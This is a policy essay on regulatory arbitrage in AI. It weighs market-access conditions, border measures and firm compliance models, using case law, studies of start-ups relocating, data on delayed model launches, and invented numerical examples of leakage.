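# Market-access conditions and border measures against regulatory arbitrage in AI

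## Regulatory arbitrage in AI and the power to refuse a sale

An AI company can train a model in one country, incorporate in a second and sell in a third. Where the rules differ, it can place each activity under the mildest law available, a practice lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. A country with strict rules has no authority over other countries' laws, but it can refuse to let any product that falls short of its requirements be sold in its own market, wherever the product comes from. States have long used this power over cars, food and medicines. It is harder to apply to AI, because the product is often a file or a stream of answers from a server abroad.

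The British case *Getty Images v Stability AI* has most of the elements of regulatory arbitrage. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training the model on Getty's photographs. Copying photographs in Britain without permission can infringe British copyright, but Stability had trained the model elsewhere. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith wrote that Getty might be able to bring its claim in the country where the training took place, but had no basis for it in Britain (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

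Getty's fallback argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy", because making it in Britain would have been an infringement. British law also forbids people to import or deal in such a copy if they have reason to know what it is (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Smith accepted that a download can count as an import, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, but the claim failed because the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, store none of Getty's photographs. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, thought ministers might see the ruling as an incentive to train abroad and enter the British market once the model is ready. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Taylor Wessing (2026) expects Stability to contest whether the law on imported articles covers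 anything intangible.

Britain is the strict country here, and the lenient one is any country whose law lets a developer copy the pictures. The example is imperfect because the dispute is about copyright, not safety, and the outcome did not depend on whether avoiding British law was Stability's reason for training abroad. But a safety law would have the same gap. A rule about how developers train models does not cover training done abroad unless the country ties the rule to the sale.

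Regulatory arbitrage, stated exactly, is the placing of development, incorporation or sales in a lenient jurisdiction to avoid the rules of a strict one. Leakage measures how much of a rule's effect drains away as a result:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{rise in unregulated activity abroad that the rule causes}}{\text{reduction in that activity that the rule achieves at home}}$$

If a rule prevents 100 releases of untested models at home but causes 30 extra ones abroad, leakage is 30% and the world has 70 fewer untested releases. If leakage exceeds 100%, the rule has increased the number of untested releases worldwide. Leakage is hard to measure because it excludes releases that would have happened abroad anyway.

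A *market-access condition* is a requirement that a product, foreign or domestic, must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a market. A *border measure* is a ban, charge or check on foreign products because of how they were made or regulated abroad. Getty's fallback argument would have turned copyright law into a border measure. An *extraterritorial rule* is a law that a state makes to place duties on people or firms outside its territory. These categories overlap. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets conditions for selling in the EU and so places duties on developers elsewhere.

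### Three channels of leakage

People usually think of regulatory arbitrage as a developer moving to another jurisdiction. How likely that is depends on what the firm has to take with it. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) looks at sales of crypto tokens after American securities enforcement tightened in July 2017, and argues that issuers could shift to Europe cheaply because token sales were mobile by design. An AI company can move its legal seat almost as easily, but not its hardware. A column in The Recursive on Europe's hopes of attracting frontier laboratories points out that a company can move its offices, staff and headquarters and still depend on American chips and cloud providers.

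Leakage can also happen without anyone relocating. If developers under strict rules have higher costs or weaker products, customers may buy from developers under lenient ones. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. A product with fewer or weaker features may well lose sales, but this is leakage only if the sales go to a rival that isn't bound by the rule. A rule that binds every seller in the market is meant to prevent that.

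The remaining channel is governments weakening their rules, or never passing them, for fear of losing developers or sales. This can happen without any company relocating, as long as governments believe that relocation would follow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives several examples. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI. British ministers delayed an AI bill partly because they worried about investment. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off that governments and companies face between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, where every market has different rules. They expect some countries with similar interests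 to form clubs in response, and others to drift towards isolation.

### Harm at the point of use, and harm elsewhere

Refusing a sale works best against harm that arises where people use the model. If hiring software screens applicants unfairly, it harms the people who apply to the employer that bought it. A country that keeps the software out protects applicants there from it, even if neighboring countries allow it.

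Other harms can reach a country even if the model is never sold there. A criminal in a lenient country can use a model to attack computers in a strict one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A country that bars models without such safeguards from its market gains little protection if someone uses one abroad. Some harms, such as the copying in the Getty case, are done before there is anything to sell. A market-access condition can reduce all these harms only indirectly, if the market is valuable enough that the developer changes how it trains or guards its models everywhere.

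*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* makes a related distinction, treating cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage as separate reasons for international rules. It adds uneven governance capacity and interoperability, and applies all four reasons to nine policy areas. It finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias mitigation. These findings fit the distinction fairly well, because a biased system mostly hurts people where it operates, so a country can do more about it alone.

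### What crosses the border

A crate of goods passes customs once, and an officer there can open it, count the contents and read the importer's name. AI reaches a foreign market by three routes, and none of them has a single checkpoint where an officer can do all of this.

A *hosted model* stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software call the model. Only questions and answers cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the developer continues to hold customers' accounts and take their payments, and it can change the model overnight or shut off a whole country. A state that later wants another safeguard can therefore demand it from the developer.

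An *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and run, does cross the border, and on Smith's reading the download can even be an import. The user then has a complete working copy, can alter it and pass it on, and needs nothing further from the developer. Because there is no sale, the power to refuse one has little effect.

*Embedded AI* is AI that is part of another product or service, or was used to make one. The seller is then usually a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, and may be in a different country from the developer. An inspector can test the driver-assistance software in an imported car, but it is much harder to find out whether an engineer used an untested model to design the brakes. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) warns that companies will exploit permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive markets through intermediaries,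 but it gives no example of a company doing so.

### Four instruments

The simplest instrument is a product standard that bars all sellers, domestic and foreign, from offering a model until it has passed certain tests or its developer has met certain duties. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes a version in which developers would need a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model, to enter a market. Such standards can also create support for similar rules in other countries. Computer Weekly reports that Abelia, a technology association in Norway, wants national law to be as close as possible to the EU's so that Norwegian firms can go on selling in the EU.

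A state can instead let the foreign product in and charge for it. When the charge matches a cost that domestic producers already bear, it is a *border adjustment*, and the EU's carbon border charge is the leading example. Border adjustments suit harms that have a price per unit. It is less clear how much a developer should pay for skipping a safety test, and the payment would not make the model safer.

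Under *jurisdictional certification*, the importing state assesses another country's AI regulation instead of each product. If it finds that regulation adequate, firms under that country's regulator can enter the market without a separate check. The EU already recognises some foreign privacy regimes in this way. This approach leaves the importing state with less to inspect and gives foreign governments a reason to regulate, but a careful developer in an uncertified country suffers for its government's choices.

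The harshest option is to exclude non-members. States form a *club* with a common standard, give one another good market access and offer outsiders worse access or none. Unlike certification, which can be one country's judgement about another, a club requires its members to agree on the standard and jointly restrict outsiders' access.

### Do AI firms move because of rules?

Warnings that companies might relocate are easy to find, though not all of them concern AI regulation. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there proved too onerous, though it stayed. Abiri also cites OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on AI and copyright, which listed "ease of compliance" among the factors that decide where companies train models. The industry group Tech Nation told a parliamentary committee that 43% of British founders were actively considering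 moving their headquarters abroad, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Anthropic's 2025 warning that American developers might have to relocate overseas was about energy supply.

Surveys and tallies from the same debate aren't much firmer. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* covers a report that a support organisation launched with the industry lobby CCIA, in which 24% of founders were considering moving their headquarters because of regulation or had already done so. That figure doesn't separate founders who had moved from those who were only considering it. A contributor to Encompass counted 74 AI companies that had left Europe over the AI Act, and an acquaintance who surveyed a network of start-ups counted 136, all supposedly gone "lock, stock and barrel".

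That last detail is hard to reconcile with the systematic evidence. In *New evidence on startup relocation*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.3% to 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate. Of those that relocate, 97% keep operations in their home country. Among comparable start-ups without venture capital, the relocation rate is 0.3% to 0.5%. Both groups face broadly the same European rules, so the roughly tenfold difference suggests that money influences relocation more than law does. The study covers start-ups in general, not AI firms alone.

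Interviews with founders suggest the same. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 usable interviews, mostly with digital and deep-technology firms, out of 440 companies approached. Fifty-five of the 71 had gone to the United States. Every one had moved only in part, typically by setting up an American holding company or sales team while the engineers stayed in Europe, and in some cases the American entity was little more than a shell. The most important immediate trigger was that investors preferred, and in 11 cases explicitly requested, a company on their own side of the Atlantic. Founders complained about regulation, and many thought the AI Act hindered experiments, but many had moved years earlier. The sample is also unrepresentative and excludes firms that faced the same rules but stayed. Asparuh Koev, who helped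 found a Bulgarian AI logistics firm in 2013, told DW that the most common advice then was already to go to the US. Companies also move in the other direction, as Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes in one case.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, go further and claim that Europe is a net gainer of AI talent from the US, contrary to the brain-drain story. They compared the addresses of inventors and applicants on AI patents. In 2022, about 98 patents had American inventors and European applicants, while 77 had European inventors and American applicants. Their conclusion seems wrong, or at least premature. A patent with an inventor in California and an applicant in Munich may simply mean that a German company runs a laboratory in California, which is closer to what Europeans worry about. The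 margin had also shrunk by more than half since 2018, and the comparison has only one year of data after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Their other main result, that regulation explains about 2% of the gap between the EU and the US in research spending relative to GDP, rests on a general index of product-market rules.

There is decent evidence that European start-ups rarely leave, that those that do leave only partially, and that capital is the main reason. There is almost no evidence about the few companies that train the most advanced models, and those companies have had little regulation to avoid. Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions turning some practices into law. A rule that delayed a frontier model by six months would be a much harder test of whether these companies would stay.

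### Abiri's case that the fear is overstated

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments have wrongly accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", the article's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief rests on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects: that a lead won through deregulation lasts, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country more secure. Against the first, Abiri cites a popular ranking on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Against the third, Abiri argues that a race without safeguards spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone, including the racers' enemies.

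The article's second assumption, "low drag", is the one that bears on arbitrage. Developers have little reason to flee good rules if those rules impose little burden. Abiri points out that China, the supposedly lawless competitor, has binding rules of its own. Its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included industry fees.

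This evidence is only partly persuasive. The drug figures show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that review imposes no burden. A survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth is presented as early AI evidence, but it was about digital assets, which usually means crypto tokens. The six-month delay at Baidu also supports the opposing case, since it is a fair example of regulation slowing a company down. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 crisis, which added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

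Even a mild rule could prompt some firms to relocate, because a firm compares the cost of complying with the cost of moving, and for a young company the cost of moving can be tiny. Founders told the European Investment Bank's researchers that an early-stage relocation usually takes several months and causes no major trouble, while older companies with valuable patents and software face heavy exit taxes. But a start-up that places a Delaware holding company above its Berlin laboratory still wants European customers, so a rule on sales still applies to it.

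## How a developer chooses between complying, making two versions and leaving

When a strict country puts a condition on sales, a company can lawfully sell a compliant product everywhere, sell a compliant version there and a different version elsewhere, or stay out of that country's market. All three responses keep the non-compliant product away from the strict country's customers, but only the first changes what customers elsewhere get.

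In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) worked out when a firm would comply, make two versions of its product or leave the market. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and they wanted to know whether it would have a Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is *de jure* when other states copy the rules and *de facto* when firms apply them worldwide, so the firm's decision concerns the de facto kind.

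### One version or two

In their model the firm first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. It does so when

$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F_n - D$$

The first five terms concern business outside the EU:

- $R_c$ is the revenue from selling the EU-compliant product there.
- $V_c$ is the variable cost of EU compliance there, meaning the part that grows with the number of customers, such as the wages of human reviewers.
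- $R_n$ is the revenue from selling a product that ignores the EU's rules.
- $V_n$ is the variable cost of meeting whatever local rules apply to that product.
- $F_n$ is the fixed cost of meeting those local rules.
- $D$ is the duplication cost, the expense of building and maintaining two products instead of one.

The fixed cost of complying with EU law is on neither side. The firm pays it as soon as it decides to stay in the EU, so it has no bearing on what the firm sells elsewhere. Rearranging the terms makes the trade-off easier to see:

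$$(R_n - R_c) + (V_c - V_n) < F_n + D$$

The left side is what the firm gives up abroad by selling the compliant version there, and the right side is what it saves by not having a second version.

For simplicity, Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a product that complies with EU law complies with the law everywhere else, and they mostly set aside the cost of proving compliance outside the EU. They also acknowledge in a footnote that firms really decide whether to leave and whether to make two versions at the same time. This matters because a firm can prefer leaving to making two versions and still prefer one compliant version to either.

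### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a developer earns a profit of 20 in the regulated market and 80 elsewhere. Compliance costs a fixed 3. The compliant version is also slightly worse or more expensive to run, so the firm loses some share of its profit wherever it sells that version.

| Cost of a second version | Profit lost by the compliant version | Payoff: one version | Payoff: two versions | Payoff: leaving | Best choice |
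|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 92 | 90 | 80 | One version |
| 6 | 10% | 87 | 89 | 80 | Two versions |
| 6 | 60% | 37 | 79 | 80 | Leave |
| 30 | 10% | 87 | 65 | 80 | One version |
| 30 | 25% | 72 | 62 | 80 | Leave |

In the first row, the firm earns 95 instead of 100 with a single compliant version, and subtracting the fixed compliance cost of 3 leaves 92. With two versions, it earns 19 in the regulated market and the full 80 elsewhere, then pays 3 for compliance and 6 for the second version, which leaves 90.

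When a second version costs 6, the firm switches from one version to two once the loss passes 7.5%, and leaves once it passes 55%. When a second version costs 30, making two never pays, because the regulated market is worth only 20. The firm then sells the compliant version worldwide if the loss is 17% or less, and leaves if it is higher.

When making two versions is expensive, a rule reaches more foreign customers but also drives firms out much sooner. Firms are slower to leave a larger market. If 40 of the 100 came from the regulated market, the firm facing the higher cost of making two versions would accept a loss of 37% before leaving.

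Selling the compliant version abroad can also bring a gain instead of a loss. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that shoppers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European requirements, as a sign of quality. If AI customers felt the same way, developers would sell the compliant version abroad without any pressure.

### Bradford's five conditions

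Bradford's theory is about markets in general. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists its five conditions:

1. The EU market is large enough that firms want to be in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to design and enforce its rules.
3. Those rules are stricter than other countries' rules.
4. Demand is inelastic, meaning that regulation doesn't much reduce how much people buy.
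5. The product is indivisible, so firms can't simply make separate versions.

The EU is a fairly large market for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world market at no less than 15%, with estimates up to 22%. But the draft Act placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and the European Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to fall in that group. Some of those systems have hardly any international market. Governments buy their own border-control software, and national or regional companies do most credit scoring. Firms that sell only at home don't spread EU rules to other countries through their products. Siegmann and Anderljung compare European chemicals rules, which spread through a global industry, with rules for metals, which did not spread because most metal firms sell within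 one region.

The EU's capacity is harder to judge. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover, and in 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million. Yet a report from the same year, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that Ireland's regulator had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved. Several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The first draft of the AI Act also required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no real dataset meets. Almada notes that the EU has since hired legal and technical experts for its AI Office.

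Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to have stricter rules than the United States, but not always stricter than China, which had already begun to regulate recommendation algorithms. The EU only needs to be stricter in some respects. Almada notes that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may go further on them. A product that meets the rules in Europe could then fail to meet them elsewhere, and the firm would need a second version whatever it costs.

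Demand inside the EU is fairly inelastic because consumers won't move abroad to get a better AI product. Businesses can relocate more easily. A manufacturer that dislikes the rules on automated machinery can build its next factory in another country and export the goods to Europe. Outside the EU, the compliant product competes with products that don't meet EU rules, so customers there will react much more to a higher price or a missing feature. The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it commissioned estimated up to 17%.

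AI fits the last condition worst. A developer can change software according to the customer's location, which a chemical company can't do with a molecule. Siegmann and Anderljung sensibly consider how much it costs to make separate versions of a product, rather than whether the product is "indivisible", because a firm can make separate versions of almost anything if it is willing to pay.

### Why rules on training are hard to split

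The cost of making two versions depends on how early in production they have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late forking. Tesla forked late when the European rules for driver-assistance systems were revised in 2018. It cut back the functions of its Autopilot system in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot is even easier to meet in Europe alone, since the company can show a line of text to visitors with European IP addresses. Identifying European users is usually cheap too, unless regulators punish every mistake.

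If a rule restricts the data a developer may use for training, making two versions means splitting them early in development. The developer has to assemble a second dataset, train a second model on it, and then test and maintain both models. It can also no longer spread the cost of one training run over all its customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and leading developers now spend far more on a model. At such prices two versions rarely make sense, so the developer either follows the rule everywhere or keeps the model out of the market.

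The developer's choice depends heavily on whether a law regulates training or only the model's behaviour. If the law requires a model to refuse certain requests, the developer can often comply by filtering the finished model's answers or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. The developer can do either for one market alone. Siegmann and Anderljung treat it as an open question how much of the draft Act developers could satisfy in this way.

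A training rule can push developers towards making two versions instead of a single global model. A law that required them to train only on European data would do this, because customers elsewhere would have little use for the resulting model. Siegmann and Anderljung expect firms to choose a single version more often in industries that replace their products quickly, and AI developers replace models often. A company that can't afford to retrain its current model may keep it out of the EU and follow the rule when it trains the next one.

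A developer needs to run a safety test on a model's weights only once, because the result holds for every copy. Siegmann and Anderljung think requirements for risk management and record-keeping are among the most likely to spread, partly for similar reasons. But the remedy may not spread with the test. If a test shows that a model needs a filter against requests for help with weapons, the developer could still switch the filter on only in the countries that demand it.

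Rules that require staff are easier to confine to one market. A 2021 report estimated that between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderated content for Facebook. The number of moderators grows with the number of users. If a law requires human oversight of each decision, providing that oversight worldwide costs far more than providing it only in Europe.

A developer can also withdraw from a use instead of a country. In 2022 OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 ruled out applications that help decide who gets credit, a job or housing, uses the draft Act classed as high-risk.

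### Breaking the rule

The firm in this model either obeys the law or leaves, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also allow for a firm that stays and breaks the law. In their game, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each firm complies or evades. The government then either tolerates any evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, a firm may withdraw.

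The game can end in four ways. There may be no regulation, companies may comply and adapt their products locally, some may comply while others evade, leaving illegal products on sale beside legal ones, or companies may leave. Lancieri and colleagues expect compliance when evasion would cost more than compliance, or when companies fear that the government will get tougher later.

The game attaches no payoffs to these moves, so it describes the options without predicting which one a firm will take. But evasion is easy to add to the illustration above. With a 10% loss and a second version that costs 6, the best lawful payoff is 89. A firm that sells its unmodified product everywhere earns 100 minus the expected fine, so it gains by breaking the law if the expected fine is less than 11. If the fine is 40, regulators have to catch and punish the firm more than 27.5% of the time to deter it. Ireland's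 backlog suggests that it isn't safe to assume they will.

Enforcement in Italy hasn't gone smoothly either. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports that the country's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT and then fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its use of personal data. In early 2026 a court in Rome overturned the fine because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for the company and Italy's no longer had jurisdiction. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

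The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows why evasion can be so easy for an open-weight model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes investigations in 13 jurisdictions after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. Italy banned the app within 72 hours, again on privacy grounds. DeepSeek lost a route to Italian customers, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model if they had the hardware.

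Lancieri and colleagues then consider several governments acting at once. Countries may keep separate regimes and accept some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. One strict jurisdiction may set the standard for everyone (the Brussels effect), as the EU did when Apple moved to USB-C charging ports worldwide. Markets may also split so much that companies need a different product in each. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively in others. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term.

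The two models are more useful together. Lancieri and colleagues treat compliance as one outcome, although whether a company complies with one version of its product or two makes a great difference to people abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung separate those cases but say much less about firms that ignore the law.

### Which laws have kept AI products out

The most systematic evidence on delayed launches is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. This amounts to 68 cases, apparently with the two markets counted separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause,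 such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Privacy law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video seem to have been hindered more than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the study period.

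This pattern fits the model quite well. A privacy rule about training data restricts training, and companies mostly held products back instead of training a separate European model. The GDPR had a different effect on ordinary websites. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular sites gave American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Offering those rights worldwide presumably costs far less than retraining a large model without certain people's data.

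The model leaves out that "leaving" is often temporary. Anthropic brought the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model available, to the EU 71 days after the American launch. That is about a fifth of a year, so in the illustration the delay would cost about 4 in lost profit, less than the 6 for a second version. Waiting can make sense for a company that expects regulators to clarify the law soon. European software developers didn't have to wait, because Anthropic opened the model's API to them on the same day as to Americans.

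The EU's rate is higher than the UK's, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is probably due to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that's right, regulators could avoid some delays by explaining the existing rules faster, without weakening them. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, says in Markeviciute (2026), *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should count delayed access as a downside when they design AI rules.

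GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, though, and a company with a late product has a reason to blame the regulator. In June 2026, for example, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that the rebuilt assistant would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals, and said that EU regulators had accepted none of its proposals for safely supporting other assistants. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that one of these proposals was an 18-month rollout plan. But Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, reports that the Commission has published a rather different account of who is blocking the launch.

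Apple did not name the AI Act as the obstacle. It also planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, which suggests that the objection was not to the AI itself. *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports that some features of an earlier iPhone system reached the EU months late and others had still not arrived. Apple delayed the new Siri for Chinese users too, for what it described as different regulatory and infrastructure reasons.

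Meta has held back more than any other company in GovAI's data. About 26% of its models reached the EU late or not at all, against roughly 15% for the UK. In July 2024 it decided to keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, out of the EU, but said it would still release text-only models there. The cause is less clear than in Apple's case. Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU* suspects the AI Act, while ActuIA blames the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act together. Privacy law seems the most likely main cause, given GovAI's findings on personal data and multimodal models.

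Lancieri and colleagues' main example of withdrawal is older and doesn't involve AI rules. They write that Google and Meta left China to avoid complying with its censorship laws. That is a fair description of Google, which stopped running its censored search engine there in 2010. Meta's case is different because China had blocked Facebook in 2009. Other foreign companies stayed and made separate products for China, so Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that companies' choices would spread strict Chinese rules abroad.

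GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Developers did limit some powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to pull Mythos and a widely available model, Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. A market-access condition cannot remove that barrier, because the seller's own government imposes it.

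The clearest delay caused by an AI rule is still Baidu's wait of about six months in China, its home market. None of the delays or exits by foreign developers described here clearly resulted from an AI law. The firm model has been tested reasonably well against privacy law, but so far hardly at all against laws written for AI.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler argued that the Act would change some products everywhere and leave many others unchanged. He expected the strongest effect on AI inside goods that the EU already regulated, such as medical devices and industrial machinery. Manufacturers save money by running one production line, so many would build to the European standard. Foreign exporters, international standards bodies and other governments would also help shape that standard.

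For AI used in services such as hiring, Engler distinguishes platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a single worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to apply European requirements to Europeans only. A firm that builds a separate résumé-screening model for each employer or country can follow the Act for its European models and choose which parts to follow elsewhere. It might keep logs everywhere, since the logging software already exists, but skip the expensive human oversight outside Europe.

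Siegmann and Anderljung mostly agree with this, but they are less confident about chatbot disclosure. Engler predicts in a Brookings paper that most websites will add the notice worldwide because it is trivial to add. Siegmann and Anderljung answer that showing it only to Europeans is just as trivial. Both are right about the cost, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero. The outcome then depends on whether customers elsewhere like the notice or find it annoying, and neither paper has data on that.

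Four years later, most of Engler's forecast is still untested. The law firm Cooley says full duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to assess compliance weren't ready. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, as the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда reports in *Щось пішло не так* ("Something went wrong"). The delay is evidence against the EU meeting Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity. It also gives companies a reason to wait before redesigning anything, because the EU may postpone the rules again.

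Engler's paper, also written before ChatGPT, concentrates on hiring tools, machines and simple chatbots rather than general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung, who did consider general-purpose models, thought a worldwide effect was plausible if compliance required changes to the original training, but that it would be weaker if developers could adjust a finished model. Almada, writing after the Act became law, is closer to Engler and expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR. Companies that might have lobbied other governments to copy EU rules may instead lobby against them if the rules are too burdensome or a second version is easy to make.

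## When access conditions stop leakage and when they do not

Siegmann and Anderljung's model covers only the firm's own decision, but a government that wants fewer unsafe models in use also needs to know where the firm's lost customers go. Here, leakage ($L$) is the rise in unsafe sales outside the rule's reach divided by the fall in unsafe sales within it.

Most sales beyond a rule's reach are abroad. If the rule binds only domestic developers, though, foreign developers' sales in the home market are beyond its reach too. If $U_0$ is the number of unsafe sales before the rule and $R$ is the fall within its reach, the number left afterwards is

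$$U_1 = U_0 - R(1 - L)$$

A rule with no leakage at all can still leave most of the problem in place if $R$ is small.

### An illustration with two countries

In this invented example, developers make 100 sales a year worldwide, all of unsafe models. Developers in the home country make 20 of these sales at home and 20 abroad. Foreign developers make 10 in the home country and 50 abroad.

Suppose the home country regulates only its own developers. Their safe models cost more or do less, so they lose 8 sales in each market to foreign rivals. Home developers go from 40 unsafe sales to 24 safe ones, while foreign developers' unsafe sales rise from 60 to 76. Leakage is the 16 unsafe sales foreign developers gain divided by the 40 that home developers stop making, or 40%. Half of this leakage is inside the home country, where foreign developers now sell 18 models instead of 10.

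Suppose the country keeps that rule, including for exports, and adds a condition on every sale in its own market. All 30 sales there become safe. Foreign developers still make 58 unsafe sales abroad, including 8 taken from the home country's exporters. Unsafe sales within the rule's reach now fall by 50, so leakage is 8/50, or 16%.

If foreign developers then sell one safe version everywhere, no unsafe sales remain. Leakage is −100% because the rule prevents as many unsafe sales beyond its reach as within it.

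| Rule | Unsafe sales at home | Unsafe sales abroad | Total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | – |
| Home developers only | 18 | 58 | 76 | 40% |
| Home developers, plus every sale at home | 0 | 58 | 58 | 16% |
| The same, and foreign developers sell one safe version | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100% |

Foreign developers might also leave the home market. The total would still be 58, since home developers could supply all 30 customers there and nothing would change abroad.

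The example assumes that total sales never change and that every unsafe sale does equal harm. The second assumption fits the most dangerous uses of AI poorly, because one capable attacker with one unsafe model could do more damage than all other buyers combined.

Nobody seems to have published a formal model of border measures on AI, so the reasoning here comes from trade and climate economics. *Potential Impacts and Challenges of Border Carbon Adjustments* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers, 2022) reviews the closest parallel, applying a country's carbon price to the emissions embodied in traded goods, and finds that legal and practical constraints can make such schemes much less viable. *AI and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler, 2018) says that its trade models are too coarse to capture privacy policy, technology standards or industrial regulation directly. ECIPE, a Brussels trade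 think tank, names that work as an exception in a sparse literature in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*. Lancieri and colleagues describe a game that is closer to the subject, but without equations.

The analogy with carbon is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, while much of the harm from AI falls on people near the user.

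### What it takes for foreign developers to change

The last row of the table is much harder to reach than the one above it. Suppose one foreign developer makes 10 of the 50 sales elsewhere and sells nothing in the home market. The other foreign developers sell 10 in the home market and 40 elsewhere. If they switch to a safe version everywhere and lose 40% of their sales elsewhere, the same rate as the home country's exporters, they give up 16 sales to keep 10 in the home market. They would do better to leave the home market, and the total would go back to 58.

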